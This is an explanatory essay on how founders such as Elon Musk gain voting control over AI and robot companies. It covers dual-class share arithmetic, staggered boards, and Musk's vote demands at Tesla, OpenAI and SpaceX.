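# Founders' demands for voting control over AI and robot companies, and what they reveal about the desire for power

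## How share votes give a founder control of a company

Voting control means holding enough shareholder votes to decide, or heavily influence, who sits on a company's board and what its shareholders approve. Founders of AI and robot companies often insist on more votes than their financial stake would give them. The best-known case is Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, which builds cars and humanoid robots, and of SpaceX, a rocket and AI company. He asked for about 25 percent of Tesla's votes and said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" there if others could oust him.

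Votes serve several purposes in a company, and a founder could demand them for one purpose while caring little about the others. The obvious motive is power, and that may be the right explanation. Judging it starts with understanding what votes do and how many a founder needs.

### From a vote to the chief executive's job

A company's board of directors, not its shareholders, manages the business or directs those who do. This rule is set out in *§ 141. Board of directors* of the Delaware General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies. Tesla is a Texas corporation, but every state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

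A founder's votes therefore protect the founder's job only indirectly, through the board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which stockholders tried to remove a chief executive by signing a written consent. A Delaware court held the consent ineffective because only the board can hire and fire officers. Shareholders who want to remove or reinstate a chief executive have to change the board first.

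How fast they can do that depends on the board's design. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without cause. But if the board is staggered, meaning only some of the seats come up for election each year, shareholders need cause to remove a director before the term ends, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. Tesla has a staggered board. UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm* reported that three of its nine directors stood for three-year terms in December 2026, and CNA's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* reported that shareholders re-elected all three, including Musk. An opponent who won every available seat would still need two annual meetings to gain a majority. This delay helps a founder who is on good terms with the directors but hinders one who has fallen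 out with them, even if that founder has a great many votes.

Besides electing directors, shareholders vote on a short list of large matters, chiefly mergers and changes to the charter.

### The arithmetic of super-voting shares

Each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, according to the Delaware General Corporation Law's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. Companies usually depart from this rule by issuing dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. The super-voting shares held by founders and insiders typically carry 10 or even 20 votes each, according to Gould and Ludlow (2026) in *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk*. The extra votes don't change a holder's economic stake, which is the portion of the company's value that the holder owns.

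If each special share carries *k* votes and each ordinary share carries one, then:

**founder's vote share = (k × founder's special shares + founder's ordinary shares) ÷ (k × all special shares + all ordinary shares)**

Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 150 of them, an economic stake of 15 percent, and outside investors own the other 850. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and the investors' shares carry one, so the founder has 1,500 of the 2,350 votes, or 63.8 percent.

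A founder who holds all the special shares and no others keeps a majority of the votes with any stake above 1 ÷ (k + 1) of the company, where k is the number of votes per special share. At ten votes a share, that threshold is about 9.1 percent. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) reach the same figure with their own example in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*. At 20 votes a share, the ratio Lyft and Pinterest chose when they went public, the threshold is 4.8 percent. American exchanges set no upper limit on the ratio.

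A founder's control also depends on who else holds special shares. Suppose early investors own 100 ten-vote shares in the invented company, leaving 750 ordinary ones. The founder's 1,500 votes are now 46.2 percent of the 3,250 total. If the investors later sell and their shares become ordinary ones, as many charters provide, the founder returns to 63.8 percent without buying anything.

Conversion also reduces the voting power a founder loses by selling shares. Suppose the founder in the original example sells 50 of their 150 shares. If the buyers received ten-vote shares, the founder would drop to 42.6 percent of the votes. If the sold shares become ordinary ones, the founder keeps 52.6 percent of the votes with an economic stake of 10 percent. Bebchuk and Kastiel studied 122 dual-class companies whose controllers had a majority of the votes or the right to elect most of the board, and found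 that 92 percent let holders convert super-voting shares into ordinary ones when selling them.

Some companies use arrangements other than a fixed ratio of votes between share classes. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold nonvoting shares to the public, which left its two founders with 89 percent of the votes and about 36 percent of the equity. Ford's charter fixes the founding family's share of the votes at 40 percent regardless of its stake, which Bebchuk and Kastiel report fell from 12 percent in 1956 to 1.78 percent in early 2015.

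SpaceX is another company with shares that carry ten votes each. Musk owns about 42 percent of its equity and controls more than 80 percent of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira (2026) in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*.

The gap between votes and economic stake matters because a controlling holder may enjoy private benefits of control, in money or in satisfaction, that other shareholders do not share. The founder with a 15 percent stake bears 15 cents of every dollar of value the company loses, but keeps all of any private benefit. Bebchuk and Kastiel show that a controller comes out ahead whenever the loss to the company is smaller than the private benefit divided by the controller's economic stake. For a private benefit worth $100 million, the 15 percent founder gains from any decision that costs the company less than about $667 million. At a 5 percent stake, the figure is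 $2 billion. This reasoning assumes that the controller acts on these incentives. Adams and Ferreira find the evidence inconclusive on whether dual-class companies are worth less as a result.

### What a quarter, a half and two thirds of the votes can do

A shareholder with 25 percent of the votes will lose if everyone else votes against them. Musk said in 2024 that a quarter of Tesla's votes would not be enough for him to control it, as Gould and Ludlow report. A 2025 Delaware statute limits the term "controlling stockholder" to those with at least a third of the voting power or a contractual right to appoint most of the board. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), this definition leaves out many founders whose influence far exceeds their votes. Delaware judges had earlier looked at each case as a whole, and in 2014 one of them accepted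 that a holder of 17 percent could count as a controller.

The older approach had some justification, because in a widely held company no other shareholder has close to 25 percent, and many never vote. Under Delaware's default rules, a meeting can go ahead once a majority of the shares is present, in person or by proxy. The candidates with the most votes win the board seats, and other ordinary questions need a majority of the shares present. Absent shares are not counted in that majority. Suppose the founder votes all 25 percent and only 60 percent of the remaining shares are present. Then 70 of every 100 shares are present, and the founder has nearly 36 percent of them. To pass a motion, the founder needs a little over 10 of the other 45, or about 22 percent. With full attendance, the founder would need just over a third of the other shares.

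Those numbers are realistic. At Tesla's meeting in November 2025, a proposal to elect every director annually drew about 2.45 billion votes for and against, or 70 percent of the roughly 3.5 billion shares outstanding reported by Electrek (2025), a news site on electric vehicles. Turnout was no higher although Tesla had, by Electrek's account, phoned even people who owned a single share to get them to vote with the board.

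That proposal also shows how a large minority can block a change. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws* (2025) reported that the proposal passed with 54 percent of the votes cast, against the board's advice. A year later Tesla still had a staggered board. According to UA.News, Tesla told its critics that changing its governing documents requires two thirds of all outstanding shares, and the 1.33 billion votes in favour were only about 38 percent of those.

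When an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all outstanding shares, an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against. A holder of just over a third can block any amendment alone. A holder of 25 percent needs about another 8 percent of the shares to be voted against it or not voted. At 70 percent turnout, 30 percent of the shares are not voted, so that holder can also block any amendment.

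Low turnout can help a founder who wants to block a proposal, but it hurts one who wants to pass a proposal that needs a majority of all outstanding shares. A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would need more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, CNA reported. A founder who held a fifth of the shares and could vote them for such a merger would need just over 30 more shares in every 100. If 60 percent of the other shares were voted, those 30 would have to come from 48, so more than three in five would have to be in favour.

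A founder with more than half the votes wins every ordinary vote, whoever attends. Bebchuk and Kastiel call this position a "lock on control". If the directors dismiss the founder as chief executive, the founder can vote them out and elect directors who will reverse the decision, though a staggered board may delay this. This control is entrenched, meaning that other shareholders cannot remove it however they vote. Delaware courts can still undo a deal between a company and its controlling stockholder, or award damages over it, unless the deal is fair or a committee of independent directors or the disinterested shareholders approved it. A bare majority is also not enough where the rules require two thirds of the votes.

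A founder can get similar protection with fewer votes overall if a separate class of shares elects some of the directors. A Delaware charter may give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. If the founder holds all of a class that elects five of nine directors, the other shareholders can't remove those five without cause, even if they all vote together. The controlling family of the New York Times Company elects 70 percent of the board this way, with less than 11 percent of the equity. A charter can also give some directors more than one vote each, or move powers away from the board. In principle, it could therefore require the founder's class to consent before anyone removes the founder from a named post.

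### Controlled companies and sunset clauses

If a founder holds more than half the votes, the company is also exempt from some stock exchange rules about its board. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq ordinarily require a majority of directors to be independent, as Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026) sets out, but they exempt controlled companies. The Nasdaq rule, in a text that the US securities regulator, the SEC (2009), published, defines a controlled company as one in which a person, a group or another company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. Such a company may also put insiders on the committees that nominate directors and set executives' pay. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that the New York exchange allows the exemption because a holder with voting control is generally entitled to decide who sits on the board, and the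 exchange did not want to take that right away.

A sunset clause ends special voting rights after a set time or event, usually by converting super-voting shares into ordinary ones. The event may be the founder's departure or the founder's holding falling below a set level. According to ISS-Corporate's *Dual Class Share Structures*, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders and prefers one vote per share, accepts time limits of seven years or less.

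Whether a clause has any force depends on its wording. The games company Zynga gave its founder, Mark Pincus, shares with 70 votes each, and promised to end this structure once the two share classes with extra votes together held less than 10 percent of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel, who called the clause "a fig leaf", calculated that Pincus could sell down to 0.15 percent of the equity without triggering it.

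### Three things votes can serve

The first is security of office, or protection against removal. Musk's "robot army" remark is, at least on its surface, about this. He said he worried that shareholders might oust him on the advice of ISS and Glass Lewis, two proxy advisers, or firms that recommend to investors how to vote their shares. A class vote on removal would be enough for a founder who wanted only security of office, and who would then have no great need to decide mergers or pick every director.

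A founder may instead want control in order to carry through a plan. Technology companies tend to defend dual-class stock this way, saying that it shelters the founder's long-term vision from impatient investors. Adams and Ferreira take the argument seriously but point out that dual-class stock also protects founders whose vision is mistaken. For a founder with this motive, keeping the job is only a means to carrying out the plan. Such a founder could retire and still want the votes, to stop a successor from dropping the project. Because most plans have some expected length, this founder should also be able to tolerate a sunset clause that runs long enough.

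A third thing a founder may want is power over others, the ability to get one's way despite their resistance. A founder who wants this would value the votes even if their job were safe and they had no particular project to pursue. Bebchuk and Kastiel list decisions that a controller with a small stake may distort, including who remains chief executive, which strategy the company follows and how large it grows. They call growth beyond what is profitable "empire building". It fits the desire for power most naturally, but a founder convinced that the company's plan depends entirely on scale would make the same choice.

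A founder with 63.8 percent of the votes gets all of this at once, so the size of a demand is little evidence of which part the founder wants. The terms may be better evidence. A founder who turns down firm protection against dismissal and insists on a majority of the votes evidently wants something besides the job. That might be power over others, or the ability to carry out a plan that depends on a merger the other shareholders would vote down.

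## Musk's call for a quarter of Tesla's votes

Tesla has one class of shares, and each share carries one vote, so Musk loses a vote with every share he sells. He sold many in 2021 and 2022. Some of the 2021 sales covered taxes on stock options, and many of the later ones paid for Twitter, which he bought in October 2022 and renamed X. He held about 22 percent of Tesla when its board granted him a very large pay award in 2018, and about 13 percent by the middle of 2025. His own sales account for much of that fall, though Tesla also issued new shares to other people.

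### The January 2024 post

On 15 January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable building Tesla into a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes. *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla* (Gerut, 2025) reprints the post, in which he said he wanted enough to be "influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Without that share, he wrote, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He had already founded a private AI company, xAI, where he could do so.

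Musk's demand was smaller than his 13 percent holding suggests, because he also had options from his 2018 award to buy about 304 million shares at $23.34 each. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) confirms that he had met the award's performance goals. Exercising the options would have raised his stake to about 20 percent, so in January 2024 he was asking for roughly five percentage points more than he could already expect.

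Fifteen days later, on 30 January 2024, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware ordered the cancellation of Musk's options. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), the proxy adviser's report to investors on Tesla's annual meeting, recounts the case. A shareholder sued in June 2018, alleging that Tesla's directors breached their duties when they approved a plan that could pay Musk up to $55.8 billion. After a trial in November 2022, McCormick found that Musk, who held only about 22 percent of Tesla, had in effect controlled it during the negotiation of his own pay, in part because of his ties to the directors. This finding is hard to reconcile with his view that a quarter of the votes would fall short of control. But she was judging a single transaction, and a higher court has since reversed her decision.

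Tesla asked its shareholders in June 2024 to approve the award again. About 72 percent of the votes were in favour, excluding those of Musk and his brother Kimbal, who is also a director. McCormick refused in December to change her decision, and Tesla and the directors appealed. That left Musk with about 13 percent of the votes and no certain way of getting more.

### Activist shareholders and the interim award

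On Tesla's earnings call of 23 July 2025, an analyst asked Musk how comfortable he was taking the company in new directions with a 13 percent stake. He replied that he wanted enough control that activist shareholders (investors who buy a stake to press for changes) could not easily oust him, and that he hoped the next shareholder meeting would deal with this. He also said, as he had in his 2024 post, that he should not have so much control that he couldn't be "thrown out if I go crazy".

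An activist would have found Tesla a difficult target. Gerut notes that Tesla's procedure for nominating directors is open only to shareholders who have held 3 percent of the company for three years. At the value she gives for Musk's stake, 3 percent would have cost about $32 billion, while the stake the activist Nelson Peltz used to fight Disney's board peaked at about $3.5 billion. According to Glass Lewis, calling a special meeting takes half of Tesla's votes, and shareholders can act without a meeting only if they all consent. An activist would have to wait for an annual meeting, and would then face the staggered board. The danger to Musk was that a small shareholder might win over the large funds, and by October he was complaining about this.

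The board acted first on his pay, granting him an interim award of 96 million shares on 3 August 2025. A committee of two directors, Robyn Denholm, the board's chair, and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, had recommended it. Musk and his brother took no part in the decision. Bloomberg's *Tesla Gives Musk $30 Billion Award, Saying 'Deal Is a Deal'* (2025) put the award's value at about $30 billion. Tesla described it as a "good faith" payment in recognition of the cancelled award, according to Camino Gonzalez's *Tesla awards Musk $29 billion in bid to keep him as CEO* (2025).

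The award set no targets for Tesla's performance. Musk had to stay for two years and pay $23.34 a share, or about $2.2 billion in all, and he would lose the shares if the Delaware courts restored the 2018 award in full. He could not sell them for five years, except to cover taxes and the purchase price. He could serve as chief executive or as an executive in charge of product development or operations, so the board evidently cared more about keeping him working at Tesla than about which post he held.

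### The September 2025 pay plan

A month later, on 3 September, the board approved a much larger award, subject to a shareholder vote. It offers Musk up to 12 percent of Tesla's shares over ten years, in twelve equal portions, according to *Tesla Trillion* (2025) by the governance firm Manifest. To earn them all, he has to raise Tesla's market value through twelve targets, from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. Tesla was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of 2024. At the final target, 12 percent of the company would be worth about $1 trillion.

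Musk would also have to meet operating targets, which include delivering 20 million vehicles, putting a million robotaxis into commercial service and delivering a million of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots, according to a Wired article quoted in The Autopian's *Tesla's Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What's Most Important*. So he would have to build a good part of his "robot army" before he received all the votes he said he needed to feel comfortable building it.

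Tesla's plan covers about 424 million shares. If Musk earned them all and also kept the interim award, he would have about 930 million of 3,749 million shares, or 24.8 percent. If the courts restored the 2018 award instead, he would have about 1,138 million of 3,957 million, or 28.8 percent. Press accounts often reached his 25 percent by adding percentages. Gizmodo's *'Corporate Terrorists' May Stand in the Way of Elon Musk's Trillionaire Status*, for example, added 12 points from the plan to his 13.5 percent of the votes. The plan would add fewer points than that, because new shares also increase the total.

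Tesla's board estimated that Musk could reach about 29 percent. If he lost in court, the plan would bring him almost exactly to the share he had asked for, and if he won, it would take him well past it. These figures assume that he sells nothing and that Tesla issues no other shares.

The board presented the award as a way to keep Musk. Tesla (2025) told shareholders in an investor presentation that it had to "retain and incentivize" him to carry out its plans. Denholm defended the award in a newspaper interview that Tesla filed with the SEC, saying Musk would get nothing unless he met the goals. Laura Montoya, the state treasurer of New Mexico, whose pension funds own Tesla shares, called the offer "unconscionable" and said Musk had already badly damaged the company. Tesla campaigned hard for the award. On 27 October alone, according to Tesla (2025), Denholm gave an interview on CNBC, the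 company updated a website devoted to the vote, and Musk posted about the vote on X.

### "Robot army"

On the earnings call of 22 October 2025, a shareholder asked what made Optimus difficult to bring to market. Musk talked about the robot's hands and the lack of suppliers, then about his voting power. He asked whether others could oust him later if he built "this enormous robot army". He said this was the only concern he was trying to address with the pay plan, and that he was not going to spend the money. He wanted at least "a strong influence" over the robots, but "not control".

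At the end of the call, Musk interrupted his chief financial officer to return to the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025). He said the right share of the votes was in the "mid-twenties approximately", which would still allow others to fire him "if I go insane".

Published versions of Musk's words differ in two places that affect how his motive looks. Electrek's *Elon Musk says he needs $1 trillion to control Tesla's robot army* quotes him as concerned with "how much money and control" he has at Tesla. The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) has "voting control", as do Wired and the transcript published by AlphaStreet, a financial news site. "Voting control" is almost certainly right, because Musk dismissed the money moments later and asked for "enough voting control" at the end of the call.

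The sources also differ on what made Musk uncomfortable. The Motley Fool's transcript says "wielding" the robot army without a strong influence, which would be a striking admission, but AlphaStreet, Wired and Gizmodo all have "building". The Motley Fool warns that it made parts of its article with language models and that the transcript may contain errors. The same transcript also has "building a robot army" near the end of the call. "Wielding" is therefore too doubtful to use as evidence.

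Electrek took Musk's correction from "control" to "strong influence" as a sign that he had let slip what he wanted and then softened it. That is possible, but he didn't invent the limit on the call. He had attached it to the same figure in a written post 21 months earlier, and again in July. Electrek also observed that Musk had often cited AI safety as his reason for wanting a part in developing AI, but didn't mention safety when he asked for influence over the robots. The worry he stated that day was about his own removal. He did speak of influence over the robots themselves, though, and not just over the company, whether or not votes would give him that.

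### The proxy advisers and the November vote

Both large proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, told investors to reject the plan. Glass Lewis called it "excessively dilutive", meaning it would shrink other shareholders' stakes too much. Vanguard, the largest outside shareholder, held 7.56 percent of Tesla in October 2025. If Musk earned every share in the plan and nothing else changed, its stake would fall to 6.7 percent. Glass Lewis also opposed the re-election of Wilson-Thompson, partly over pay practices.

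On the October call, Musk described the advisers ISS and Glass Lewis as "corporate terrorists". He argued that index funds, which buy shares of every company in a market index, let the two firms decide how to vote. He said the firms therefore control a company in practice if such funds own enough of it.

Musk was right that the funds matter. By Glass Lewis' figures, four managers known for their index funds (Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Geode) together held 19.1 percent of Tesla, more than he did. His claim about the advisers is weaker, because shareholders approved the plan on 6 November 2025. *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*, a record kept by PRI, an investor network that promotes responsible investment, records 77 percent in favour. The widely reported "more than 75 percent" was a preliminary figure announced at the meeting.

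A rough count suggests that at least some of the big index managers ignored the advice. If about 2.45 billion shares were voted on the plan, as on the proposal for annual elections at the same meeting, the 23 percent against came to about 560 million shares. The four managers held about 635 million, so if they voted all their shares, they can't all have voted against.

Musk's own shares made the result look slightly better for him than it was. If he voted all 507 million of them for the plan, support among the other shareholders was about 71 percent, close to the 72 percent who backed his 2018 award in a June 2024 vote. That support doesn't mean they would keep him whatever he did, but in late 2025 he was not close to being ousted.

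### How the 13, 15 and 20 percent figures fit together

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed McCormick's decision in December 2025 and restored the 2018 award, according to *Elon Musk Exercises 304M Tesla Options, Now Holds 1.12B Shares* (2026), an article from Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. Musk forfeited the interim award in April 2026, as its terms required. Tesla registered the shares for the restored award on 24 April in its *Form S-8* (2026), and Musk exercised the options in June.

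Reports of his holding therefore vary mainly because they count different awards. The table shows the steps. Its last column gives the share of all other votes that opponents would need to outvote him on an ordinary question, assuming he votes all his shares and 70 percent of the remaining shares are voted.

| Stage | Musk's shares (millions) | All shares (millions) | Musk's share | Other votes needed to beat him |
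|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, before the interim award | 411 | 3,229 | 12.7% | 60% |
| October 2025, with the interim award | 507 | 3,325 | 15.2% | 63% |
| June 2026, after exercising the 2018 options | about 696 | about 3,500 | 19.9% | 68% |
| The share he asked for | | | 25% | 74% |
| If he also earns the whole 2025 plan | about 1,120 | about 3,920 | about 28.5% | 79% |

The count of 411 million shares comes from the August 2025 filing reproduced in FinancialReports' *SEC Form 4* (2025), which lists the 96 million interim shares separately. Adding them explains most of the gap between 13 and 15 percent. Glass Lewis gives 15.32 percent for October, which implies that Musk had acquired about 2.6 million more shares by then.

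Basenor's 2026 figures put Musk's holding at 1.12 billion shares, which would be well over a quarter of Tesla, but his stake at about 19.9 percent. The percentage excludes the 424 million shares of the 2025 plan, which Tesla has issued to him as restricted stock but he has not yet earned. He has signed a voting agreement and an irrevocable proxy that cover them. Without them he has about 696 million shares. That is somewhat less than his old holding plus 304 million new shares, probably because he gave up some of those to pay for the rest.

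Musk's share of the votes matches his 20 percent share of the company only if he can vote the shares from his 2018 award before they vest. According to Basenor, those shares don't vest until January 2028, and Musk can't sell them before 2033. A merger with SpaceX would change all these figures again, but the two companies have not agreed to one.

The last column also gives some meaning to "strong influence", but not "control". With about 13 percent, Musk would lose an ordinary vote if three fifths of the other votes went against him. With 25 percent, it would take nearly three quarters, which shareholders could still reach if he really did "go insane". At the board's estimate of about 29 percent, they would need almost four fifths. Opposition on that scale is possible in theory but very hard to imagine at Tesla, where about 29 percent of the other votes seem to have gone against him in November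 2025.

### What the share sales show

In 2022 Musk sold Tesla shares, and the votes attached to them, to buy Twitter. He later asked Tesla for votes as pay. His choice to sell shows that he valued owning Twitter more than the votes he gave up, which counts against the idea that influence over Tesla has always come first for him.

Musk's share sales in 2022 are weaker evidence than they look, because the votes were worth less to him then. He still had his 2018 options, which McCormick did not cancel until 2024. He may also have thought less about robots, but the plan for them was not new in 2022. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, recalled on the October 2025 call that Musk had described the company's cars as robots on wheels more than four years earlier, and said that Tesla began developing its robot from that idea. So Musk was selling votes after he had started the project he now says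 he needs them for. Most likely, he did not expect robots to matter as much as he now thinks they will, or did not expect anyone to try to remove him.

Musk sold part of his minority stake in Tesla and bought Twitter outright. The sales don't show that he was indifferent to power. Someone who wanted to run a company without interference could easily have made that exchange, and so could someone who simply cared about Twitter.

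His request for the votes back is weaker evidence of how much he values them than a purchase would have been. Going from 13 to 25 percent on the open market would have cost about $128 billion at Gerut's July 2025 valuations. Even Musk could hardly have raised that without selling or borrowing against much of what he owned, and what he added by October was tiny in comparison. Receiving the votes as pay requires effort and some money from him, while the other shareholders bear the dilution. Almost anyone would accept more votes on those terms. Carrying out his threat to build elsewhere would probably have reduced the value of his own Tesla stake, but a threat is also an ordinary way to bargain for more pay.

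The pay plan also can't show whether Musk wanted the votes or the money, because every Tesla share comes with both. Tesla could have raised his percentage without giving him anything by buying back other people's shares. But it would have needed to buy about half the company, for more than $500 billion, and it had about $41 billion in cash and investments. Extra votes without extra wealth would have been a better test of his motive. Musk said on the October call that Tesla had looked for a way to give him super-voting shares but had found none for a company already on the stock market. Electrek replied that there were better ways to increase his votes without diluting everyone else, but did not name one.

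## What Musk sought at OpenAI and obtained at SpaceX

Musk told Tesla's shareholders that he wanted enough votes to be influential, but not so many that nobody could overturn him. He gave up little by accepting that limit, because he had 13 percent of the votes and Tesla had found no way to give him super-voting shares. OpenAI and SpaceX are better tests of whether he wanted such a limit. In 2017 OpenAI's founders were designing a new company and could choose any structure they agreed on. In 2026 Musk already controlled SpaceX when it prepared to sell shares to the public.

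### The OpenAI negotiation of 2017

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit AI laboratory, with Musk among its founders and main donors. By the summer of 2017, its leaders thought they would need far more money than donors would give, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. In March 2024, after Musk had sued, OpenAI publicly said that during those talks he had wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive.

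Shivon Zilis, an adviser who passed messages between the two sides, wrote to Musk in late August 2017 with questions from two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wanted to know whether he required absolute control, or whether everyone else acting together could overrule him. They also wanted a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Musk replied within minutes that this was annoying and that they should start a company themselves.

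The talks continued anyway, and in mid-September Musk described the board he wanted in an email that OpenAI published in December 2024. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Sam Altman would hold three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 people, or perhaps 16. At 16, his four seats would give him 25 percent influence, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with.

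He asked for the same share at Tesla more than six years later, so he evidently didn't invent the figure to win a larger pay award. It seems to be roughly what he thinks a person needs to be safe on a board of reasonable people.

His proposal did not commit him to reducing his share of the board to 25 percent, however. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven, where he had a majority. The other founders would have had the same veto, so he could not have filled the board with allies. But his control would have shrunk only if he allowed it, and Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee that it would shrink.

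Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September. He recalled Musk saying that he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual work). But he told Musk that the negotiation had shown that "absolute control is extremely important to you". As an example, he noted that Musk had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he had also said he hated being a chief executive. Sutskever feared that Musk would keep control as the company came closer to AGI, whatever he intended now.

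Musk's demand for the CEO title reveals more about his desire for power than the number of board seats he wanted. Someone providing most of the money will often ask for control at the start, and four of the seven seats would have given Musk that. The title would have added a job he said he disliked and let the public know he was in charge. However, his remark about the title was reported by someone who was bargaining against him. Sutskever's email also asked Altman why the same title mattered so much to him, and complained that Altman's stated reasons had changed.

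Musk ended the discussions that day. He told the others either to do something on their own or to continue as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Early in 2018 he endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, where he had about 22 percent of the votes. He would have been chief executive either way, but with less formal control at Tesla than in the company he had proposed.

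Musk's own lawyers filed Zilis' and Sutskever's emails as court exhibits, which made them public in November 2024. OpenAI had an interest in publishing emails that made Musk look controlling, but it did not select these. The lawsuit went to trial in 2026 over OpenAI's charitable purpose and what its leaders had promised Musk, so a verdict for either side would not settle what he had wanted for himself. The emails, written before any lawsuit, are better evidence of that than testimony given nearly nine years later.

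### SpaceX's share classes and the removal clause

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. xAI had absorbed X the year before, so SpaceX now owns the company that Musk sold some of his Tesla voting shares to buy. He has much firmer control over SpaceX than over Tesla. In June SpaceX offered shares to the public for the first time.

SpaceX offered buyers Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, sets out several further rights for Class B holders. Voting separately, they elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a board of eight. All shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk can choose those as well because he has a majority of all the votes. Class B holders must also separately approve certain mergers and sales, and any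 change to their rights.

Musk holds more than 90 percent of SpaceX's Class B shares, and only a majority of that class can remove him from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. Even a unanimous board could not remove him without that majority.

Class B shareholders can elect most of the board for as long as any Class B share exists. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities the charter permits. A Class B share normally becomes an ordinary share when sold, but holders can pass shares to relatives and certain trusts without losing the extra votes, so Musk's control could pass to his heirs.

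Shareholders would also find it hard to challenge Musk in court. To sue on the company's behalf, they need 3 percent of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offer price of $135. They also give up jury trials in disputes over how the company is run, and cannot bring class actions unless SpaceX agrees.

The removal clause alone would have protected Musk from being removed, so the power to choose the directors and veto a merger must have some other purpose.

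### How 85 percent of the votes becomes 82

When SpaceX's IPO filing became public in May, Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* reported that Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes. SpaceX listed him with 12.3 percent of Class A, which had about 6.93 billion votes, and 93.6 percent of Class B. Class B had about 5.95 billion shares with ten votes each, or 59.5 billion votes, counting some shares that Musk had an option to buy. He therefore held about 0.85 billion Class A votes and 55.7 billion Class B votes, which is 85.1 percent of the total of 66.4 billion.

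The options covered 350 million Class B shares. Under SEC rules, a company counts options that a person can exercise within 60 days as if that person already held the shares. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, issued in Europe on 5 June, leaves out the options and gives 84.3 percent before the offering and 83.6 percent after it. The table recalculates these figures from the share counts in the American filing, which differ slightly from the European ones.

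| What is counted | Musk's votes (billions) | All votes (billions) | Musk's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026, with his options | 56.5 | 66.5 | 85.1% |
| The same date, without his options | 53.0 | 63.0 | 84.2% |
| After the sale of 556 million new Class A shares | 53.0 | 63.5 | 83.5% |
| After 83 million extra shares and the purchase of Cursor at $135 a share | 53.0 | 64.0 | 82.8% |
| 1 May 2026, with his options but without unearned shares | 43.5 | 53.4 | 81.4% |

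SpaceX has bought Cursor, a software company it had an option to buy for $60 billion in Class A shares. Shares issued to employees would lower Musk's voting percentage a little further. Ordinary dilution would therefore produce a figure of about 82 percent, so that figure doesn't mean he gave up any votes. Leaving out the shares he has not yet earned also gives nearly the same number.

Dilution is no real threat to Musk's control of SpaceX. If the company issued all of the roughly 36 billion Class A shares its charter authorizes and Musk bought none, he would still have about 58 percent of the votes.

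### Votes on shares he has not earned

On 13 January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion Class B shares, which he can vote before he earns them. The shares are divided into 15 portions, and he earns none of them unless SpaceX establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. To earn them all, he must also raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion. Kevin Murphy, a finance professor at the University of Southern California, called the Mars goals "pretty pie-in-the-sky" in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*.

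A second award, of 302 million Class B shares, followed in March. It depends on market value and on data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. Musk can vote these shares too. The two awards give him about 13 billion votes, a fifth of the total, on shares he may never own outright. Without them, he would have had about 79 percent of the votes after the public offering instead of 83.5 percent.

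Musk's unearned shares currently add little to his control, but they would matter a great deal if he sold stock. If he sold every SpaceX share he has earned and kept his job, his unearned shares would still carry about 46 percent of all votes and 77 percent of the Class B votes. He could still choose five of the eight directors, and nobody could dismiss him without his agreement. Nothing suggests that he plans to do this, but the possibility shows how far the awards have separated his votes from his money. A controlling shareholder normally has at least some wealth that falls when the company does badly. If Musk held only unearned shares, he would instead lose the chance of a future payment that depends on establishing a city on Mars.

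The usual figure for his economic stake, about 42 percent before the offering, excludes the unearned shares. With those shares included, his stake was about 48 percent.

The March award also comes closer than anything at Tesla to a choice between votes and money. It replaced an xAI award that would have paid Musk in Class A shares. He had already earned the first portion, about 25 million shares worth $3.4 billion at the expected offer price. SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including the shares he had earned, and gave him almost the same total number of Class B shares. He had yet to earn any of these, and the new condition about data centres made the target harder, but he could immediately vote about 302 million shares with ten votes each.

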